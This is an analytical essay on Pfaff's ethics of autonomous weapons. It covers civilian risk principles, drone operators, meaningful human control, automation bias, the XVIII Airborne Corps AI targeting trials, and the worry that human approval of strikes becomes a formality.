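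A hypothetical example shows how demanding Applbaum's principle is. Suppose a hundred civilians live near a battle, and each faces a 5% risk of death if soldiers direct the fire, so about five will die. If machines cut everyone's risk to 3%, about three will die and the principle is met. Now suppose the machines cut the risk to 2% for eighty of the civilians but raise it to 9% for the other twenty, who are shepherds carrying long sticks that the software tends to mistake for rifles. The expected deaths are 1.6 among the eighty and 1.8 among the shepherds, or 3.4 in all. That is still fewer than five, but the principle is not met, because the army can't claim to be using the machines for the shepherds' sake.

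Pfaff might reply that nobody knows in advance who will be unlucky. He makes a similar argument about the 1991 Gulf War, when the Pentagon gave soldiers a drug against nerve gas without their consent. Iraq never used the gas, but some soldiers suffered side effects from the drug. Pfaff admits that the case fits the principle imperfectly, but he thinks it would have been rational to take the drug without knowing one's own chances. A villager who didn't know whether he was a shepherd would likewise choose the machines, since he would face a 3.4% risk from them and a 5% risk from the soldiers. But shepherds know that they are shepherds, and the army could find out how its software treats them. Pfaff's answer therefore requires tests that break the risk down by group, not just evidence that fewer civilians die overall.

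It also matters what machines are compared with. The companion article includes Applbaum's qualification that a person must be no worse off than under the available alternatives, and one alternative is not to attack. Sparrow makes a related objection to the claim that civilians would consent to robots because they fear soldiers more. He argues that the army offering this choice poses both threats, so their consent is worth little. In Williams's story, the army would be the officer, not Jim. This is a good objection if the attack is unjust. But if the attack would be permissible with soldiers, the civilians face that risk anyway, and comparing machines with soldiers seems fair.

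When asked what he would say if machines saved civilian lives, Sparrow told Ethics & International Affairs that justifying killing by the lives it saves can justify anything. Firebombing a kindergarten might also save lives if it shocked the enemy into surrender. Pfaff can easily answer that Applbaum's principle forbids the attack, however many people it would save, because the children would be far worse off. Because Pfaff isn't simply adding up deaths, his argument is better than the usual claim that robots would kill fewer civilians.

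Still, Pfaff only partly answers Sparrow. He has a good reply on behalf of civilians, since a commander who chooses machines because they endanger every civilian less has thought about those civilians as people, and it would be odd to call that disrespectful. But Pfaff also holds that a machine's correct judgment can still be morally wrong, and a lower risk of error doesn't remove that wrong. He also offers little reply on behalf of enemy soldiers, who are at the centre of Sparrow's argument, beyond the remark about the Islamic State fighter. They may gain nothing from these machines. A weapon that finds them more reliably probably raises their risk, unless commanders hold fire more often because the robot is expendable, as Riesen hopes.

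### Soldiers without risk

The warrior ethos is the identity and set of virtues, such as courage and restraint, that soldiers are thought to gain by facing danger and deciding whether to kill. P. W. Singer argued in *Wired for War* (2009) that unmanned systems completely separate warriors from risk for the first time. He says warriors get their identity from conquering fear, not from its absence. Sparrow's *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots* (2010) likewise describes drone operators as needing no physical courage. Pfaff observes that crossbows, rifles and artillery had already moved soldiers further from the people they killed. In his view, autonomous weapons are new because they can also distance soldiers from the decision to kill. He quotes an Air Force lieutenant from Singer's book who said "It's like a video game" about unmanned strikes in Iraq.

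Other operators have reacted in the opposite way. Pfaff reports that many American drone operators quit in 2015, some because of overwork and some because they felt responsible for horrors. A drone crew may watch a man for a long time before a strike and then have to look at the result. Brandon Bryant, a former operator, recalled watching a man in Afghanistan bleed to death and his body become the same colour as the ground. Another pilot doubted that the crews who bombed German cities in the Second World War had agonised over those raids as much as he had over killing one man in a car.

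These are a few striking testimonies, and operators who suffered badly may be the most likely to talk. The companion article adds a 2017 study that documented both moral disengagement and intensified guilt about killing without risk among drone operators. It also cites a 2019 study of British operators, which suggested that working hours and shift patterns contributed at least as much to mental injury as traumatic images did. Pfaff concludes that different people will react differently, and that leaders should watch for harm and try to reduce it. This is sensible, but all the evidence concerns people who choose the target themselves. The operator of an autonomous weapon would do much less of the watching and little of the choosing. That may prevent trauma, which Riesen would count as a benefit, but it may also make indifference more likely.

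Pfaff also worries about how society will treat soldiers who take no risks. He argues that society rewards soldiers because they accept danger and hardship on its behalf, and that soldiers who faced neither would be closer to technicians than warriors. Americans disputed whether drone operators should receive a medal that ranked above the Bronze Star, which normally goes to people serving in combat zones. New technology may also change who joins the military. The Army's cyber command, for example, has discussed changing its physical requirements to attract people with the right skills.

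Contractors might do some of the work instead, which would let the government shift the cost of their injuries elsewhere. Pfaff cites a finding that 80% of contractors sent to Iraq had health insurance while they were there, but that it did not cover symptoms that appeared after they came home. He warns that if civilians held most of the expertise, the armed forces could become a bureaucracy that manages civilian skills while a few soldiers bear the danger. He doesn't think a change in the warrior's identity is necessarily bad, but he thinks armies should prepare for it.

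Pfaff's remedy, in the PRISM article, is to rotate the operators of AI systems through posts that expose them to risks in keeping with the conflict, which would prevent a class of "riskless" soldiers from forming. This seems to conflict with his principle that a state should expose its soldiers to as little risk as possible. But if the dangerous posts have to be filled anyway, rotation only shares the danger more fairly. It would be wrong to create danger just to preserve the operators' identity as warriors. Rotation also has a practical drawback, since a good software operator may be a poor infantryman and endanger the people beside him.

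Rotation would not satisfy everyone who thinks risk matters morally. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, describe a contentious but widely held view that combatants may harm each other because each side puts the other at risk. On a strict reading of this view, an operator who is safe when he kills isn't excused by having been in danger six months earlier. But the strict reading is hard to accept, because it would also make much artillery and missile fire wrong.

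### Practice in deciding

Rotation can't make up for the loss of moral skill that the philosopher Shannon Vallor describes. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she argues that courage, compassion and honour develop through repeated practice in making moral decisions, especially about the use of force. If machines make those decisions, soldiers get less practice and may lose the skill, much as workers in other trades have lost skills to automation. She thinks this could happen even if a person supervises the machine and can intervene. She bases her argument on a theory of how people acquire virtues and an analogy with other kinds of work, not on measurements of soldiers. The argument is still plausible, and it should worry Pfaff in particular because he relies on people to notice when a machine has gone wrong. They may become worse at this if they seldom have to judge for themselves.

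In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz dispute the idea that killing without emotion is morally better. They draw on the history of systematic killing to argue that methodical violence encourages people to devalue the victims and erodes the moral agency of those who kill, and they expect autonomous weapons to have both effects. The history shows that a lack of passion does not protect against atrocity, which is a fair reply to Arkin. But the same history is weaker evidence that autonomous weapons would cause atrocities, because people who organise mass murder have usually decided to kill civilians before they choose a method. An army that sincerely tried to spare civilians would be using the weapons for a different purpose.

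Drone crews in Ukraine are a partial counterexample to Singer. Many of them work within a few kilometres of the front, where Russian forces hunt them, so fighting with unmanned aircraft takes considerable physical courage. They usually choose their targets, although software in some drones now steers the last part of the attack. If software also chose the targets, a crew might face as much danger as before but get almost no practice in deciding whether to kill. Pfaff's rotation would leave operators in much the same position unless some posts required them to make that decision.

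## How human judgment should be kept in targeting

One of the strictest proposals for meaningful human control comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an activist group unconnected with the Red Cross. As Pfaff summarises its 2018 guidelines, operators must be fully aware of the target area and its context. They must also have time to consider what the target is, whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and what other harm it may do, and they must be able to call off the attack.

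Pfaff objects that armies don't meet this standard with the weapons they already have. Soldiers rarely know everything about the area they are firing into, and a soldier who has fired a rifle can't stop the bullet. He finds it odd to ban future weapons for failing a test that present ones also fail. Soldiers also can't always take time to deliberate, since any delay in firing at an incoming missile may get people killed.

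Pfaff is right that "full" awareness is too much to ask, but the rifle is a poor comparison. A rifleman has already picked his target, and the bullet usually arrives within a second or two. An autonomous weapon might search for an hour and then attack something its user has never seen. Meanwhile, civilians may arrive or enemy soldiers may surrender, so being able to call the weapon back matters much more. Unlike a rifleman's mistake, a software fault can also recur in every copy of the weapon, and Pfaff and colleagues themselves warn that the speed and scale of AI can compound errors. Supporters of a strict standard can therefore consistently ask more of these weapons than of rifles.

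### Pfaff's four conditions

Pfaff wants a standard that reflects what people can actually do. In the PRISM article he sets four conditions:

- Everyone who builds, buys or uses the system must do their job with the war convention in mind.
- Commanders and operators must know what the machine is doing, and enough about how it works to understand how it will interpret their instructions.
- They must be able to prevent violations, either by authorising every potentially harmful action or by monitoring the machine and stopping it.
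- If operators cannot intervene, they should use the system only where they can trust it to perform at least as well as human soldiers.

The last condition arguably no longer describes human control. It requires good results, and someone can have good reason to expect those without being in control, as an airline passenger does. A commander has more say than a passenger because he decides where and when to launch the weapon, and he may be able to limit the area it searches, how long it flies and what it attacks. If he sets tight limits on a weapon whose behaviour he can predict, he seems to control the attack even though he can't stop it. Trustworthy performance alone does not supply such limits, but Pfaff separately asks states to specify conditions for use, which could.

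In a note, Pfaff declines to use the common terms for humans "in", "on" and "off" the loop, because people contribute to the machine's decision in all three cases by designing, producing or using it. That is true, but if any such contribution counted as control, every weapon would be under human control and the standard would rule nothing out.

The comparison between autonomous weapons and human soldiers also has to cover more than total deaths, as in the example of the shepherds. Pfaff and colleagues make the same point about software that tends to mistake hospitals for legitimate targets.

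### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. It is a problem for any scheme that relies on people to stop a machine, because they may not intervene even when they can.

Pfaff describes software that some American units in Iraq used to choose the safest convoy routes, based on reports of attacks and other incidents. One convoy was attacked on a recommended road, and American soldiers died. Convoys had stopped using that road because it had earlier ranked among the most dangerous in the area. With no convoys to attack, the reports of attacks stopped, and the software came to rate the road as safe.

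The software apparently did not account for traffic. If twenty convoys use a road and two are attacked, the risk is roughly one in ten, but the absence of attacks on a road that no convoys use is almost no evidence about its risk. Anyone who remembered why the road was empty could have caught the error. Pfaff, who heard the story from a colonel, doesn't say whether anyone pointed it out, so the case is better evidence of bad data than of people ignoring what they knew.

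His other case is the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis air defence system could operate autonomously, but the crew had set it to its lowest degree of autonomy and could override it at any point. In Pfaff's account, the aircraft's path and radio signature were consistent with an airliner, but the system registered it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and the crew took the machine's judgment as fact.

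Pfaff relies here on Singer's *Wired for War* and a 1993 article in a naval journal. Keeping people in charge did not save the passengers, but the shooting is an example of automation bias only if the computer identified the aircraft as an F-14. If sailors misread correct data or applied the F-14 label themselves, it would instead show how stress and the expectation of an attack mislead people.

Pfaff also cites a study of how the South Korean military adopted decision support systems. Institutional pressure, mature computer infrastructure and support from top management mattered most, while the quality of the information had no significant effect. Pfaff and colleagues later present this as a finding about trust, but the 2020 article presents it as one about adoption. The two differ because soldiers may use a system they distrust if their superiors tell them to.

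Pfaff recommends teaching operators where a machine's bad judgments come from, and having them act on its uncorroborated output only when the mission requires it. He also wants designers to make the output explainable, at least to the operator.

### The XVIII Airborne Corps experiments

Pfaff and colleagues spent two years observing exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps tested AI for targeting. The corps commander, Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, had asked during an early exercise, "How do I trust this system?"

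The Army divides targeting into deciding what to attack, detecting it, delivering the attack and assessing the result. The corps used AI mainly for detection. Software trained on labelled images searched sensor images for objects such as tanks and gave each identification a confidence score. People then confirmed that the target was legitimate and that the corps had a suitable weapon. The software could find a group of tanks, but it couldn't work out what kind of unit they belonged to or what the enemy intended to do with them.

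Human control slows targeting, which gives the enemy an advantage if it finishes its own targeting first. In a large war, an army may need to attack thousands of targets a day. Software could find thousands of possible targets in satellite images within seconds, but analysts would then have to check them one by one.

To ease this bottleneck, Pfaff and colleagues propose giving the commander a dial for how much risk to tolerate. A controller would combine this setting with the software's confidence to determine how much checking people should do. The setting and the confidence could each be low, moderate or high, giving nine combinations. If both were low, a person would have to verify every step. If both were high, the software would do everything up to the final authorisation, which an officer would still have to give. The categories would overlap so that a tiny change in a score would not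 suddenly remove a check. A commander fighting in a crowded city might choose a low setting, and one whose troops were about to be overrun in open country might choose a high one.

Pfaff and colleagues call the choice between speed and control a "false dilemma", because the software gives better output when people interact with it. This argument is only partly convincing. Analysts' corrections do improve the software, but the dial is meant to let commanders gain speed by accepting less checking. The software can also report high confidence when it is wrong. They mention that a small piece of tape on a stop sign led self-driving cars to read it as a 60-mile-an-hour sign. If an enemy fooled the targeting software in a similar way and it reported high confidence, people would check that target least.

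Commanders need to know more than the software's confidence score. Pfaff and colleagues want them to understand what data the software learned from, how fresh the current data are and when performance drops, for example when a satellite views the ground at too much of an angle. They also need to know what else the object could be. If the software is 80% sure that it has found a tank, the remaining 20% may be the chance that it has found nothing that matters, or the chance that it has found a school bus. A commander could reasonably attack in the first case and hold fire in the second. If the army can't train the software to recognise buses, and buses are likely to be nearby, the commander should tolerate less risk.

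Pfaff and colleagues propose an especially useful test of the software, which compares its confidence scores with how often analysts overturn its identifications. If the scores are accurate, about 200 of every 1,000 identifications made with 80% confidence should be wrong, and analysts should overturn roughly that many. The test could also expose automation bias. If analysts overturned only 20, either the software would be much better than its scores suggest or the analysts would be approving targets without enough scrutiny.

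After three exercises, the system's error rate was judged to be comparable to that of human targeteers, and possibly lower. That is encouraging, but exercises can't fully reproduce the pressure of war or an enemy determined to fool the software.

### Puzzles, mysteries and fit

By August 2026, Pfaff thought reliability was the wrong test for some of the work armies want AI to do. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help find. Whether a vehicle is a tank is a puzzle, because someone can in principle check the answer and retrain the software if it was wrong. Predicting what the enemy will do is a mystery, because no one can verify the answer when the commander has to act. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was good, since the best available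 plan can fail and a badly reasoned one can succeed.

Pfaff also argues, following the philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors, that AI may be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention to it and lose the skills they would need to correct it. Suppose software gets 10% of its identifications wrong and alert analysts catch nine in ten of the errors, so that 1% get through. A better version gets only 2% wrong, but its bored analysts catch just a quarter of the errors, so 1.5% get through and the system as a whole is worse. If the analysts still caught more than half of the errors, the better software would let fewer through than the original did, so an army has to test the people and the software together.

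Pfaff's alternative is to ask how well people, models and data together fit a given battlefield. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff divides this into three tests:

- **Representation:** whether the system shows what matters accurately and intelligibly, including how uncertain it is.
- **Inference:** whether it helps people to form plausible explanations that fit the evidence and can guide action.
- **Adaptation:** whether it supports good decisions and learns from their results.

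Pfaff opens the monograph with an example. Sensors detect a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. The formation looks routine, but software flags it as unusual because the vehicles are too spread out for a defence and too irregularly spaced for an attack. Soldiers in the operations centre suggest that the formation may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences or a command post. They adjust the software to look for electromagnetic signals, supply vehicles and communication patterns that would support either explanation. The software also searches earlier reports for a precedent and updates its analysis as evidence comes in.

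To test representation, the staff could ask whether the software flagged the odd spacing without burying it in false alarms. To test inference, they would score how well each explanation fits the evidence, including the possibility that the spacing means nothing. If a drone then flies over the valley and finds no air defences, adaptation requires the staff to lower their confidence in that explanation and reconsider the others, and the software should help them do so.

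This is a sensible way to run a headquarters but a less useful standard for deciding whom to kill. Pfaff concedes that no one can fully assess a decision until it has been carried out, and by then it may have wrongly killed someone. He also says that fit only has to be good enough, just as a predator can miss some of its prey and survive. Unlike a predator's misses, however, an army's mistakes about targets can kill civilians. None of the thirteen measures Pfaff lists is expressly about harm to civilians, although he says that systems should take legal and ethical constraints into account.

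Pfaff's 2026 work concerns command and targeting systems that support human decisions, not weapons that fire on their own, so it does not retract his 2020 view. He recommends that designers identify the points where a person must intervene, particularly when uncertainty affects strategic concerns.

Pfaff's later argument suggests a limit on autonomous weapons that he doesn't state himself. In 2020 he argued that commanders could use a weapon they couldn't stop if they could trust its performance. If past performance is good evidence of how a weapon will handle puzzles but poor evidence of how it will handle mysteries, commanders should use such a weapon only for puzzles. It might be acceptable to let it identify an enemy radar, but not judge whether a man walking towards a checkpoint means to attack or surrender.

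### Whether approval becomes a formality

Keeping a person in charge achieves little if that person approves whatever the software recommends. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the disarmament group Project Ploughshares, warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* (2026) that judgment may become "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". Marijan argues that AI influences which information commanders see, which options look credible and how long they have to think. The software may therefore have shaped the decision before an officer formally authorises a strike.

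Marijan discusses an American strike in 2026 on a girls' school in southern Iran, which killed at least 157 people, most of them students. Many people asked whether AI had played a part. There were strong signs that the war involved AI targeting, with some 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours. But she says later reporting suggests that outdated intelligence was probably responsible, rather than AI itself.

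It is still relevant to how armies use such software, because stale data can mislead both people and machines. Pfaff and colleagues had recommended a display showing when each source was last updated and whether it was fresh enough for targeting. Such a display could help prevent this error, but only if someone had the time to look at it and the authority to stop the strike.

Marijan also cites the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in an American strike in Iraq in 2024. An investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged using AI to help with targeting. The acknowledgment establishes that AI was involved, but not that it caused his death or that the people reviewing the strike had too little time.

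Her worry about time is plausible even without these cases. Pfaff cites a finding that AI let the XVIII Airborne Corps's fire support staff do with 20 people work that had taken significantly more people during the Iraq War. Suppose 20 people, each working twelve hours, had to review 2,000 targets in a day. With one reviewer per target and no other duties, they would have about seven minutes for each. That may be enough time to confirm a tank in open desert, but it is probably not enough to find out whether a building listed as a barracks is now a school.

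Deptula, a retired Air Force general, is much less worried. He argues that appropriate rules already exist, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles for AI, and that designers can build in suitable human oversight. He also points out that unmanned aircraft can usually stay over a target longer than crewed ones, which allows more time to be sure before attacking. This is a good point, because autonomy can sometimes give people more time for judgment.

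His other arguments are weaker. He says weapons that select targets are by definition not indiscriminate, but a weapon can select the wrong targets. He also expects faster targeting to shorten wars and so reduce casualties on both sides. Pfaff and colleagues reject that kind of reasoning as too speculative. They note that people made similar arguments for bombing cities in the Second World War, which often did little to weaken the enemy's resolve. They require a demonstrable link between the technology and less harm to civilians and other legally protected people.

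Pfaff and colleagues take a position on existing procedures between Deptula's and Marijan's. They call the Pentagon's directive a good start, but say that its requirements for reliable systems and lawful use do not deal with every ethical problem. Marijan wants commanders and operators to have the training, time and authority to question the software, and wants records that allow independent review. If those records showed how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they rejected one, outsiders could check whether approval had become a formality.
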